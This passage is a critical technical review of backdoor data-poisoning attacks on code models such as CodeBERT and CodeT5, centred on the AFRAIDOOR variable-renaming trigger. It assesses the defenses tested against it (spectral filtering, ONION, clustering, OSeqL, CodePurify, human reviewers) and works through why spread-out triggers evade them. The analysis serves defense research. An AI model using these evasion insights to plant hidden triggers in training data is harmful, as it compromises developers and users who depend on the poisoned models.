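Σ [ L_C(I(x), τ) + λ · s(I(x)) ]

where s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets its weight. AFRAIDOOR is the case λ = 0. Two triggers differ because their sketches differ, and no detector has any influence on the result, so AFRAIDOOR's attacker is not adaptive.

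Any evasion AFRAIDOOR achieves is therefore a by-product, so its successes are more worrying than those of an attack tuned against the detector. An attacker who tunes λ well should do at least as well, since λ can always be set to zero, but how much better is unknown. The attacker would have to compute the score s with their own copy of the detector, and a spectral score computed on a small LSTM might be a poor predictor of the same program's score in CodeBERT.

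### Short programs

AFRAIDOOR fails more often on short functions. Among triggered examples within the models' 256-token limit, Yang and colleagues found that failed attacks averaged 49.66 tokens and successful ones 76.70. They attribute this to short functions having too few names to replace, so the search can't insert enough adversarial features to activate the backdoor. The attack would be weakest on programs like the `mean` function, which has roughly 24 tokens and two renamed variables.

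This explanation is plausible, but they measured the length of the functions, not the number of names. Their second explanation is that examples that look more like clean code are more likely to get a clean response. Comparing functions of the same length with different numbers of variables would help distinguish the two explanations.

In the extreme case, a function has no local variables. Read literally, the algorithm would return such a function unchanged. If selected for poisoning, the function would enter the training set as ordinary code with the target as its label. The victim model would learn nothing about the trigger from such examples, and a reviewer could notice that the description has nothing to do with the code. The effect of length on the overall results is small, though. Without a defense, only about 4% of attacks failed on summarization and about 2% on method naming.

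### Would the names fool a model nobody had poisoned?

AFRAIDOOR's triggers are also adversarial examples, so its ASR may include cases where the variable names would have misled the victim even without poisoned training. An experimenter can measure this by giving the same triggered inputs to a model trained only on clean data. The backdoor accounts only for the amount by which the victim's ASR exceeds the clean model's rate of producing the target.

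On summarization the baseline is almost certainly close to zero, since success means producing one particular eleven-word sentence. The baseline for method naming is less clear. "Load data" is a short, common kind of name, and a clean model might well suggest it for a function whose variables have become `load`, `path` and `data`. The surrogate learned from clean code which names go with that output, and a victim trained on the same code could have learned the same associations. Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors to such correlations in ordinary training data. But the baseline could also be low, because the search is a weak adversarial attack that computes one gradient on a different architecture and doesn't check the result.

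How often AFRAIDOOR's names fool a clean model matters most for the results after a defense. On method naming, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded 77% of the time after the spectral defense had filtered the data. If its names fooled a clean model 10% of the time, even a perfect filter would leave an ASR-D of about 10%, which a reader would wrongly blame on the filter. If the rate were 50%, much of what looks like a surviving backdoor would be an ordinary adversarial weakness, and removing training data would not fix it.

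The baseline can be large when the target is a common output, as Lee and colleagues showed for defect detection. When the attacker poisoned a randomly chosen 0.1% of the programs, a dead-code trigger drawn from a grammar had an ASR only 2.4 points higher than it had on an unpoisoned model. Defect detection has only two labels, so this figure doesn't carry over to method naming, but it shows that a raw ASR can be a poor measure of the poison's effect.

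The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues gives no success rate for AFRAIDOOR's triggers on an unpoisoned model. It refers readers to a supplementary spreadsheet for its full detection results, but those are a different measurement. The abstract of the 2024 journal version, in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, covers three defenses and the attack success rates with and without them. It doesn't mention a test on an unpoisoned model, though an abstract might well leave that out. The 2026 paper on a sharpness-aware attack, which uses AFRAIDOOR as its main point of comparison, doesn't report the figure either. The experiment would have taken little extra compute, because Yang and colleagues had already fine-tuned all three victim models on clean data to obtain reference BLEU scores and only needed to run the triggered test sets through them.

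## 2023: AFRAIDOOR against spectral, clustering and perplexity defenses

Yang and colleagues tested AFRAIDOOR against three automatic defenses and against human readers. They attacked CodeBERT (2020), PLBART (2021) and CodeT5 (2021). These models are small by current standards, and each was fine-tuned for a single task, so the results may not carry over to large coding assistants.

Each victim model learned two tasks from 300,000 Python functions. These were summarization, or describing what a function does, and method naming. The attacker poisoned 5% of the functions, or 15,000. For comparison, the experiments also used the fixed and grammar triggers from 2020, but the fixed `if` statement now raised an exception instead of printing a message.

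The defender had information that a real defender would lack. The spectral defense was given the exact poisoning rate, and in one of the ONION tests the defender also knew the length of the trigger in each function. These advantages make AFRAIDOOR's successes more impressive. But the detectors ran in only a few configurations, so their failures don't show that the methods can't work.

### What the spectral defense found

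The detector scored each training function by how far its CodeBERT encoder output lay from the average along the top one, two or three singular vectors, then removed the highest scorers. At a removal ratio of 1 it removed as many functions as the attacker had poisoned, and at 1.5 it removed 1.5 times as many. The table shows recall in percent, with the averages as printed in the paper.

| Task | Trigger | 1 vector, ratio 1 | 2 vectors, ratio 1 | 3 vectors, ratio 1 | Average, ratio 1 | Average, ratio 1.5 |
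|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | AFRAIDOOR | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 6.87 |
| Summarization | Fixed | 94.47 | 94.89 | 94.96 | 94.71 | 99.33 |
| Summarization | Grammar | 94.96 | 94.76 | 94.24 | 94.97 | 99.71 |
| Method naming | AFRAIDOOR | 29.26 | 24.66 | 35.52 | 29.81 | 36.80 |
| Method naming | Fixed | 85.21 | 92.37 | 90.44 | 89.34 | 93.47 |
| Method naming | Grammar | 41.07 | 90.76 | 91.70 | 74.51 | 79.14 |

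Random selection would give a recall of 5% at a ratio of 1 and 7.5% at a ratio of 1.5. On summarization, the detector's recall of 1.42% is well below chance. It found about 210 of the 15,000 poisoned functions, while random selection would have found about 750. Because nearly everything it removed was clean, filtering slightly raised the poisoned share of the training set, from 5% to 5.2%. On method naming, its recall of 29.81% is about six times chance, but it still left about 10,500 poisoned functions in the data, 3.7% of what remained.

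Yang and colleagues write that "around 85%" of AFRAIDOOR's triggers bypass detection, against less than 12% for earlier triggers. The first figure is 84.4% before rounding, the mean of average bypass rates of 98.6% on summarization and 70.2% on naming. The second is 11.6%, averaged over both tasks and over the fixed and grammar triggers. For the grammar trigger alone, it would be 15.3%.

On naming, the detector found 41% of the grammar trigger's poison with one singular vector and about 91% with two or three, so the average combines one failure with two successes. A test with only one vector would have made grammar triggers look fairly stealthy on this task. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had already recommended ten vectors, but the main results use at most three. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* that researchers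 often run this defense with poor settings.

As the first section noted, the last column must show recall. But the printed formula is for precision, which can't exceed 67% at a ratio of 1.5. At a ratio of 1, the detector removes as many functions as were poisoned, so precision and recall are equal and the headline numbers are unaffected.

The single-vector recall for AFRAIDOOR on summarization is also odd, because it jumps from 1.16% at a ratio of 1 to 15.4% at a ratio of 1.5. If both values are correct, about 1% of the 15,000 highest-scoring functions were poisoned, but more than a quarter of the next 7,500 were. Many poisoned functions could rank just below the cut-off, but 15.4 could also be a misprint for 1.54, which would fit the results for two and three vectors (2.78% and 2.42%). If so, the error carried over into the average, because 6.87 is the mean only if the entry is 15.4.

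### Lower poisoning rates

All these results are for 5% poisoning, which requires planting a lot of code. At 0.5%, or 1,500 functions, recall for the fixed trigger fell to 89.06% on summarization and 46.32% on naming, and recall for the grammar trigger fell to 0% on both tasks. At 1%, recall for the grammar trigger was 91.13% on summarization and 12.10% on naming.

The drop is consistent with the variance argument from the 2020 section. The shift needed to produce the top singular direction rises from about 4.6 clean standard deviations at 5% poisoning to about 14 at 0.5%.

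Yang and colleagues conclude that AFRAIDOOR is stealthier than the other triggers across poisoning rates. At a 0.5% rate, it can't be stealthier than the grammar trigger, which has a detection recall of 0%. An attacker who can plant only a few poisoned samples may gain little stealth against this detector from AFRAIDOOR's elaborate search, since random dead code already evades it.

### Attack success after filtering

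Yang and colleagues count every triggered input that the detector catches as a failed attack, so their ASR-D reflects filtering of both the training data and the test inputs. The table shows averages over the three victim models.

| Task | Trigger | ASR (%) | ASR-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | AFRAIDOOR | 95.94 | 92.98 |
| Summarization | Fixed | 100 | 8.23 |
| Summarization | Grammar | 100 | 9.70 |
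| Method naming | AFRAIDOOR | 97.77 | 77.05 |
| Method naming | Fixed | 100 | 12.71 |
| Method naming | Grammar | 100 | 14.41 |

The paper reports results of 10.47% for the fixed trigger and 12.06% for the grammar trigger, each averaged over both tasks. It reports AFRAIDOOR's results separately for each task, as 77.05% and 92.98%, which average 85.0%.

The paper gives PLBART's ASR-D for AFRAIDOOR on method naming as 86.86%, but the correct figure is 76.86%. The paper also reports a drop of 20.15 points from 97.01%, which gives 76.86%, and its average of 77.05% is correct only with that value.

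ASR-D combines two defenses, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. For AFRAIDOOR on method naming, if the detector removed 15,000 functions, 3.7% of the retraining data was still poisoned. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, a 1% poisoning rate was enough for attacks on summarization to succeed every time. The retrained model therefore probably kept its backdoor, and most of the 21-point drop probably came from filtering test inputs.

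The same question matters more for the fixed trigger, where the defense looks like a success. At a removal ratio of 1, the defense would have left about 800 poisoned functions in the summarization data, or 0.28%. An ASR-D of 8% could mean either that retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor or that the backdoor survived intact and the detector caught 92% of the triggered inputs. In the second case, a developer who cleaned the training data but didn't check inputs after deployment would still have a compromised product.

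Filtering changed the BLEU score on clean code by at most 0.8 points in all 18 combinations of task, model and trigger. On these datasets, a defender who suspected an attack could probably remove much more than 5% or 7.5% of the data with little loss of performance on clean code.

### Deleting suspicious words

ONION, which Qi and colleagues designed, scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the perplexity of the text. Both the original method and *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) compute perplexity with GPT-2. The defender deletes the suspicious words and gives the rest to the model being defended. The original method selects these words by comparing each score with a threshold, which lies between −100 and 0 according to *MSDT* (2022).

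Yang and colleagues first measured how well ONION finds triggers. They ranked the tokens of each triggered function by suspicion score and told the defender M, the number of trigger tokens in that function. The defender then examined the top M or 1.5 × M tokens. Because GPT-2 was trained on English text, they computed perplexity with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on code. They also tried CodeBERT and the poisoned victim models. The table shows the percentage of trigger tokens found among the top M.

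| Task | Trigger | CodeGPT | CodeBERT | Poisoned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | AFRAIDOOR | 13.22 | 21.56 | 19.22 |
| Summarization | Grammar | 21.33 | 22.74 | 27.12 |
| Summarization | Fixed | 41.58 | 29.42 | 29.50 |
| Method naming | AFRAIDOOR | 13.22 | 15.64 | 22.53 |
| Method naming | Grammar | 21.33 | 18.48 | 32.45 |
| Method naming | Fixed | 15.75 | 16.33 | 36.25 |

ONION's detection rate for AFRAIDOOR is the lowest or tied for lowest in every column for both tasks, but some of the gaps are tiny. On method naming with CodeBERT, ONION found 15.64% of AFRAIDOOR's trigger tokens and 16.33% of the fixed trigger's. When the defender examined 1.5M tokens in that setting, AFRAIDOOR and the grammar trigger tied at 24.96%. Yang and colleagues write that grammar triggers are harder for ONION to find than fixed ones. This holds on summarization, but on method naming with CodeGPT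 and CodeBERT, ONION found grammar triggers more often than fixed ones.

The detection figures alone don't show whether ONION did better than guessing. Choosing M tokens at random from a function of T tokens finds, on average, a share M/T of the trigger, and this share differs between attacks. A fixed trigger has perhaps a dozen tokens, in functions that average about 125, so chance is around 10%. For renamed variables it can be much higher. In the `mean` example, the names `disk` and `load` fill five of about 24 positions, so chance would be about 21% if every occurrence counts as a trigger token. If that is typical, finding 13% to 23% of AFRAIDOOR's trigger tokens could be no better than random.

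At least one row of the CodeGPT results looks like a copying error. AFRAIDOOR scores 13.22% on both tasks, and the grammar trigger scores 21.33% on both. Each trigger's values also match across tasks to two decimals when the defender examines 1.5M tokens. Using the same triggered functions for both tasks would explain the matches, since CodeGPT has no information about the victim's task. But the fixed trigger should then also score about the same on both tasks, and it scores 41.58% on one and 15.75% on the other.

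The next test, which was closer to how a developer would use ONION, deleted the k most suspicious tokens from each triggered input, with k from 1 to 5, and counted how often the model no longer produced the target. Against the fixed trigger, deleting one token was nearly always enough.

The grammar trigger withstood more deletions. On summarization, deleting one token stopped only 3.33% of the attacks, but deleting five stopped over 95%. On method naming, deleting one token stopped 74.93%, and deleting two stopped over 95%. A likely explanation is that a model trained on thousands of variants of a useless statement can still recognize one with a token missing, whereas a model trained on only one exact statement depends on all of it. This can't be the whole reason, because the same grammar was much more fragile on method naming.

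Against AFRAIDOOR, ONION stopped far fewer attacks, and the number hardly changed between one deletion and five. The renamed identifiers are spread through a function, so much of the trigger remains after five deletions. Deleting a name can also break the syntax. Removing `disk` from `disk = 0` leaves `= 0`, which isn't valid Python, so perplexity may well rise and make the name look less suspicious than it should. Replacing every occurrence of a suspicious name at once would avoid both problems.

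The formula for this test uses the symbol for a model retrained on filtered data, but the test must have used the poisoned models. On summarization, the grammar trigger still succeeded on 96.67% of inputs after one deletion, whereas it would have succeeded on about 10% with a retrained model.

ONION is still used for code despite this mismatch. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) again describes it as a test of whether hidden triggers in code can be found.

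### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned network gives clean and triggered inputs the same label for different reasons. A clean input has features of the target class, while a triggered input has features of its original class plus the trigger. To separate them, the defender trains the network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations, reduces their dimension and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centers.

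The method normally runs separately for each label, as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes. Clean data should split into two clusters of roughly equal size, while in a poisoned class, one cluster should be about the size of the poisoned share. Summaries and function names don't form a few classes, so Yang and colleagues clustered the whole dataset at once. The first two columns of numbers are their results at 5% poisoning, and the last is calculated from them by multiplication.

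| Task | Trigger | Smaller cluster's share of all data (%) | Poisoned share of that cluster (%) | Share of all poison in that cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | AFRAIDOOR | 48.31 | 9.41 | 91 |
| Summarization | Fixed | 45.58 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Summarization | Grammar | 42.08 | 12.25 | about 100 |
| Method naming | AFRAIDOOR | 46.44 | 3.50 | 33 |
| Method naming | Fixed | 36.22 | 12.02 | 87 |
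| Method naming | Grammar | 38.57 | 5.34 | 41 |

Clustering failed to detect any of the triggers. The smaller cluster always had at least 36% of the data, and more than 87% of its members were clean. The results at 0.5% and 1% poisoning were no better. Because clustering couldn't find even a fixed trigger, its failure to find AFRAIDOOR isn't evidence of stealth, and Yang and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

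The last column does, however, give weak evidence against their claim that input-specific triggers keep poisoned examples from gathering. On summarization, all the functions with the fixed trigger fell into a single cluster, as did practically all those with the grammar trigger. (The exact product is 103%, so the poisoned share may have been slightly above 5%, or the clustering may have used a sample.) About 91% of the AFRAIDOOR functions also landed in one cluster, when an even spread would have put 48% there. The evidence is weak because a cluster of 145,000 functions is a very loose gathering, and because method naming showed no such concentration.

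In one important sense, the method could have been run for each label, because all the poisoned examples have the same label. In the summarization data, 15,000 of the 300,000 functions have the same eleven-word description about loading data from the disk. A developer could find them immediately by counting duplicate descriptions, without a model and regardless of the trigger. The repetition is less obvious in method naming, where real functions are also called "load data", but 15,000 of them would still stand out. All three attacks share this weakness, so it doesn't affect the comparison between triggers. But a stealthy attack on a real dataset would need varied targets as well as varied triggers, and these experiments don't test that.

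### Three programmers read the code

Yang and colleagues also asked three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, to find the poisoned functions. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. Each read three sets of 375 functions, one for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Poisoned functions found, by reader (%) | Average found (%) | Average time (minutes) |
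|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Grammar | 86.67, 80, 100 | 88.89 | 67 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 0, 6.67, 6.67 | 4.45 | 126 |

The detection rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each set probably had 15 poisoned functions, and the two readers who found 6.67% of the AFRAIDOOR functions found one each. Their "false positive rates" of 95% and 95.65% must be the share of flagged functions that were clean, which implies that they flagged 20 and 23 functions. Flagging that many of the 375 at random would find 0.8 or 0.9 of the 15 on average, so these readers did about as well as chance.

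Interviews afterwards helped explain the difference. After noticing the same exception statement a third time, the first participant found the other fixed triggers with a code editor's search function. The second tried the same with grammar triggers, but searching didn't find the others, so he had to read the code again. For AFRAIDOOR, the first participant ended up marking functions that contained "messy code".

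The readers almost certainly saw the functions without the attacker's labels, because someone who noticed an exception that appeared three times would surely have noticed the same odd description appearing fifteen times. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that people can't pick out renamed variables by reading code alone. A reviewer of a real summarization dataset would also see the descriptions, and might notice that one of them doesn't fit.

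Yang and colleagues report that the differences between AFRAIDOOR and the other triggers, in both time and detection rate, are significant at p < 0.01 by a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. A p-value that low is impossible with three readers per condition. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible exact two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Pooling the two other triggers into a group of six doesn't bring it below 0.01 either. The difference in detection rates is large enough to be clear without a test, but three people are too few to show how much programmers vary.

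Manual review would also be slow. At 126 minutes for 375 functions, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read all 300,000, and the readers in this study would have found very few of the poisoned ones.

### Errors and later versions

The August 2023 version of the paper, which includes ONION, clustering and the user study, has other errors. The spectral defense's recall for the fixed trigger on method naming is 89.45% in the introduction but 89.34% in the results table. A summary of the user study has the placeholder "xx%" instead of the difference in reading time. According to the same summary, participants found every example poisoned with the other triggers, but they found 88.89% of the grammar ones. These errors don't change the main result, that AFRAIDOOR evaded the spectral defense far better than the other triggers did at 5% poisoning.

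In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Yang and colleagues keep the figures of 85% and 12% and now state that they apply to the spectral defense. They no longer give attack success rates after filtering, and write only that the rates for earlier triggers fall "dramatically" while AFRAIDOOR's stays high. The abstract of their November 2025 conference talk has all the original numbers again. It describes the detection result as a bypass of "the defense process", without naming the spectral defense or mentioning that the 85% averages two very different tasks.

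## 2023 to 2024: Defenses that remove parts of the input

Unlike ONION, occlusion defenses measure how removing each part of the input changes the suspect model's own output, so they don't rely on the trigger looking odd. OSeqL (December 2023) removes lines of code, and CodePurify (October 2024) masks names and statements. Both check inputs after deployment and need only the model's predictions and its confidence in them.

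### OSeqL removes one line at a time

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, built OSeqL for models that classify code. It has six steps:

1. Run the model on the program and record its label and probability score.
2. Split the program at its line breaks and drop the empty lines.
3. For each remaining line, delete that line alone, run the model on the rest, and record the new label and score.
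4. Apply an outlier test to the list of new scores.
5. Discard any outlier whose label matches the original one.
6. If several outliers remain, report the line whose removal changed the score most. If none remain, report that the program has no trigger.

The simplest of their outlier tests takes the lower and upper quartiles of the scores, Q1 and Q3, and flags any score below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). They also tried two machine-learning tests, isolation forest and elliptic envelope, and a majority vote of all three.

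One example is a C function from the QEMU emulator that allocates memory without checking whether the allocation succeeded. A poisoned CodeBERT labeled the function safe when the unused declaration `int capacity = 5333;` was inserted as a trigger. Removing any other line left the model's score between 0.000075 and 0.001475. Removing the declaration moved the score outside that range and changed the label to vulnerable. A person would then check whether the program uses `capacity`.

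Hussain and colleagues tested five models on two tasks: detecting defects in C functions and deciding whether two Java methods are clones, meaning they do the same thing. They poisoned 2% to 5% of the training data by adding one line of dead code and changing the label from "defective" to "safe" or from "clone" to "not a clone". The table shows their results for the majority vote when it ignored reported lines that contained only a curly brace. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

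| Model | Defects: recall (%) | Defects: clean inputs flagged (%) | Defects: F1 | Clones: recall (%) | Clones: clean inputs flagged (%) | Clones: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 100 | 34 | 0.85 | 100 | 77 | 0.72 |
| CodeT5 | 97 | 31 | 0.85 | 100 | 72 | 0.74 |
| PLBART | 100 | 52 | 0.79 | 100 | 60 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa | 99.7 | 56 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| BART | 95 | 41 | 0.81 | 100 | 92 | 0.69 |

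RoBERTa has no clone results because its backdoor hardly worked on that task, with an ASR of 0.28%.

The high recall partly follows from the choice of test inputs, which included only triggered programs whose trigger had changed the model's label. Since the trigger was a single line, deleting it restored the clean program, which the model labeled differently. Step 5 could therefore never reject the right line, and OSeqL could miss a trigger only if the outlier test failed. This is a fair way to measure recall on attacks that work, but it gives little evidence about triggers that a single deletion cannot undo.

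False positives are a bigger problem. Across all settings, OSeqL flagged an average of 55% of the clean programs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. Its F1 averaged 0.78 and 0.72, respectively, but half of each test set was clean, so flagging every program would have given an F1 of 0.67. If one input in a thousand contained a trigger, the 55% rate would leave a reviewer about 550 clean functions to examine for every triggered one. The reported lines were compared with the known triggers automatically, so this manual review was not tested.

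In the C programs, 39% of the false positives were lone curly braces, nearly all closing braces. Deleting one breaks the syntax, which can change the model's label for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Ignoring braces raised the average F1 for defect detection from 0.74 to 0.82. But every remaining false positive is a clean program whose label changes when a line is removed. Low model accuracy can't fully explain the false positives, because the clone detectors were at least 95% accurate and had more false positives than the defect detectors, which were about 63% accurate.

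Every trigger in these experiments was a single line of dead code, such as an unused variable declaration or an assertion that is always true, so the experiments didn't test renaming. The OSeqL paper cites AFRAIDOOR but doesn't test it, and it acknowledges that subtler triggers might defeat the method. The published version couldn't have run on AFRAIDOOR's tasks, because step 5 requires a change of label, while summarization and method naming produce text. Even if OSeqL did report a line with a renamed variable, a reviewer would see working code, with no dead statement to confirm the alarm.

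### CodePurify masks names and statements

In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to cover renaming triggers and generation tasks as well. CodePurify uses a parser to find the identifiers and statements in a program. Each statement is a complete unit, such as a whole multi-line `if` block. For each distinct identifier, CodePurify makes a copy of the program with every occurrence of that name masked. For each statement, it makes a copy with everything in the statement masked except reserved words.

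It then runs the suspect model on each copy. If c is the model's confidence in its original output and c_i its confidence in that same output after masking element i, the element's suspicion score is

I_i = |c − c_i|

For a classifier, the confidence is the probability of the label. For a model that generates text, it is the average probability of the tokens in the original output. CodePurify turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and computes their entropy:

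P_i = e^(I_i) / Σ_j e^(I_j),  H = −Σ_i P_i log P_i

High entropy means that the scores are similar. Mu and colleagues expect this for clean code, because a normal prediction draws on many parts of a program. Low entropy means that one element dominates, which they take as a sign of poison. If H is below a threshold t, CodePurify masks the element with the highest score, and a separate copy of CodeBERT fills the gap. The suspect model then runs on the repaired program. For names, replacing the element avoids the broken syntax that deletion would cause.

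CodePurify masks all occurrences of a name together, but it masks and scores only one name at a time. It replaces only one element.

The formula as printed can't produce the published results. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the smallest. With ten elements, one with a score of 1 and the others with 0, the entropy is 2.23, barely below the maximum of 2.30. Even with two elements, it can't fall below 0.58. At the recommended threshold of 0.1, this rule would never flag a program with more than one element. The paper also reports that accuracy on clean code rises as the threshold t increases from 0 to 0.1. Under the printed rule, a higher threshold means more repairs, which should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The software behind the experiments must work differently, perhaps by rescaling the scores, and a developer who implemented the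 defense from the paper could produce one that does nothing.

### What CodePurify stopped

Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify on CodeBERT and CodeT5, in 48 combinations of model, task, poisoning rate and trigger. The tasks were defect detection, clone detection and program repair, and the poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. Three of the four triggers were dead code: the fixed and grammar triggers from 2020 and one from a later attack, CodePoisoner. The fourth, also from CodePoisoner, renamed an identifier to a name the attacker had chosen in advance. Mu and colleagues cite AFRAIDOOR but didn't test it either.

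Without a defense, attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time. The table shows the success rates with each defense, averaged here over both poisoning rates. The dead-code rates are also averaged over the three triggers.

| Task and model | OSeqL, dead code (%) | OSeqL, renaming (%) | CodePurify, dead code (%) | CodePurify, renaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 53.5 | 94.9 | 41.1 | 53.6 |
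| Defects, CodeT5 | 69.0 | 92.3 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 43.6 | 98.2 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 43.4 | 99.1 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| Repair, CodeBERT | – | – | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | – | – | 1.6 | 5.5 |

OSeqL had almost no effect on the renaming trigger, as expected of a method that removes lines. CodePurify stopped most of these attacks, so masking every occurrence of a name works when the trigger is a single fixed name.

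The attack success rates that remain after defense are hard to interpret for the defect detectors. The attack succeeds when the model labels a defective program as safe, and Lee and colleagues found that even an unpoisoned model can do that more than half the time. CodeBERT's rates of 41% to 54% after CodePurify may therefore consist mostly of ordinary errors, in which case the defense could hardly have lowered them further.

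CodeT5's figures are surprising in the other direction. A success rate of about 4% means that the model labeled about 96% of the repaired programs as defective. Its accuracy on clean code was only 60.5%, and 1,255 of the 2,732 test programs were defective. If it recognized 96% of the defective programs in their clean form, it must have labeled about 69% of the sound ones as defective. Otherwise, the repair itself must make CodeT5 more likely to label programs as defective. Each model's miss rate on clean defective programs would settle the question, but it isn't reported.

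The clearest evidence comes from program repair, where the target was a specific infinite loop that a clean model would hardly ever write. The remaining 1% to 6% are therefore probably attacks that got past the defense. The renaming trigger was not especially hard to catch on that task, however. The spectral defense reduced the renaming attacks to between 0% and 6%, but left 96% to 98% of the dead-code attacks intact.

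CodePurify cost little on clean code, at most 1.5 points of accuracy on average and less than 0.2 BLEU points on program repair. The entropy test is essential for this. When they switched it off and repaired every input, the BLEU score on program repair fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. They also tried masking only names or only statements. Without names, the defense was almost useless against renaming, and without statements it was much weaker against dead code. (Their closing advice on which of these two variants suits which attack has them the wrong way round.)

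Chen and colleagues later tested CodePurify on natural backdoors, where the trigger is a single long identifier such as `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`. In defect detection, the attack success rate fell from 37.7% to 15.4% for CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 29.1% for UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model. For CodeT5, where the attack hardly worked even without the defense, it fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. The results were weaker in summarization, where the rate fell from 8.3% to 6.2% for CodeBERT and from 16.0% to 8.4% for UniXcoder, but rose from 3.0% to 3.6% for CodeT5. These tests should suit CodePurify, because masking one name removes the entire trigger. The mixed results suggest that even then the entropy test or the ranking often misses it.

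### When no single part carries the trigger

OSeqL and CodePurify both assume that one removable part of the input accounts for most of the backdoor's effect. Many dead-code triggers fit this assumption. AFRAIDOOR renames all of a function's local variables, so the trigger's effect could be spread over many names.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a poisoned classifier gives each program a score z, and its confidence in the attacker's label is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Without a trigger, one program has a score of −1 and a confidence of 0.27. Adding a dead-code line as the trigger raises the score by 5.8 to 4.8 and the confidence to 0.99. Removing that line returns the confidence to 0.27 and changes the label, so an occlusion defense should easily find it.

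Now suppose the attacker renames six variables instead, and each new name adds a sixth of the same 5.8, or about 0.97. The model is just as confident as before, but masking the names has a very different effect:

| Names masked | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.83 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 0.27 |

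Masking any one name lowers the confidence by only 0.013. CodePurify would compute six small, equal suspicion scores, which it treats as a sign of clean code. OSeqL would also miss the trigger, since no single deletion would change the label.

This can happen even when the names contribute unequally. In the example, removing one part changes the label only if that part contributes more than 4.8 of the 5.8, or 83%. If two variables share the effect equally, masking one leaves a confidence of 0.87, so the label doesn't change.

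The same reasoning applies to dead code. If either of two identical dead lines is enough to activate the backdoor, the other can still activate it after one is removed. Hussain and colleagues mention an earlier attack that inserted its trigger several times to get past ONION, but they tested OSeqL only on programs with one trigger line.

How evenly a real model divides a trigger's effect among the trigger's parts has to be measured, and there are no published results for either defense on AFRAIDOOR. The closest measurements come from Ye and colleagues, who trained CodeBERT defect detectors on triggers made of two rare coding patterns and then tested the detectors on inputs with only one pattern. For one pair, at 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded on every input with both patterns, on 89% with only the first and on 80% with only the second. Removing either pattern would have left most of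 these attacks working.

Other pairs were much less balanced. Averaged over three poisoning rates, one trigger succeeded 81% of the time with both patterns, 80% with the stronger one alone and 27% with the weaker one alone, so an occlusion defense that removed the stronger pattern would have stopped most attacks. Across all the pairs, removing one pattern lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 69.5 percentage points. The weaker pattern also became more effective by itself as the poisoning rate increased. In one pair, its success rate rose from 13% at 1% poisoning to 74% at 10%.

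There were only two of these patterns, and they were the same in every poisoned program. AFRAIDOOR's names vary from program to program, so the victim model can't rely on any particular name, which suggests it learns many weak cues. But the pieces of a single identifier can differ a lot in importance. Chen and colleagues removed one piece at a time from natural triggers and found that most removals had little effect, while removing the piece most strongly associated with the target had a large effect. In code search, removing `filename` from the identifier above moved the triggered code from an average rank in the top 31% of results to the top 41%.

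Yang and colleagues found that deleting up to five tokens with ONION hardly weakened AFRAIDOOR, which is consistent with a trigger spread across several names. But ONION chose those tokens by perplexity and often deleted ordinary code, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each name contributes. A direct test would mask one variable at a time in each triggered function and record the changes in the confidence of a model poisoned with AFRAIDOOR.

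### Masking every name

One possible fix is to mask all the names at once, which in the illustration lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.27, the same drop as removing the dead-code line. Masking every occurrence of one name, as CodePurify does, prevents a repeated name from hiding the effect but doesn't help when the effect is spread over several names.

Clean predictions also depend on names. Suppose a clean function starts from the same score of −1, and its real names add 3, for a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. Masking all its names lowers the confidence to 0.27, a drop of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the poisoned function. A threshold between the two drops would be unreliable, and some clean functions would depend on their names even more. The problem should be worst for summarization and method naming.

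No published experiment with either defense measures how much masking all the names lowers clean performance. BLEU dropped by 25% to 32% when CodePurify repaired every input, so careless repairs can lower performance a lot, but each of those repairs replaced a single element, which could be a whole statement. Clean performance stayed higher when Mu and colleagues masked only names, one at a time, than when they masked only statements. That is encouraging, though masking all the names removes far more information.

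Ye and colleagues tested a different way of changing many names at once, by having a general-purpose language model rewrite the code. Each of ten models rewrote 100 poisoned programs and disrupted between 92% and 100% of the AFRAIDOOR triggers. They consider this rewriting too expensive for datasets of millions of programs. They don't report how it affected the code model's performance on clean inputs, or give measurements for the simpler remedy of renaming every identifier to a standard form.

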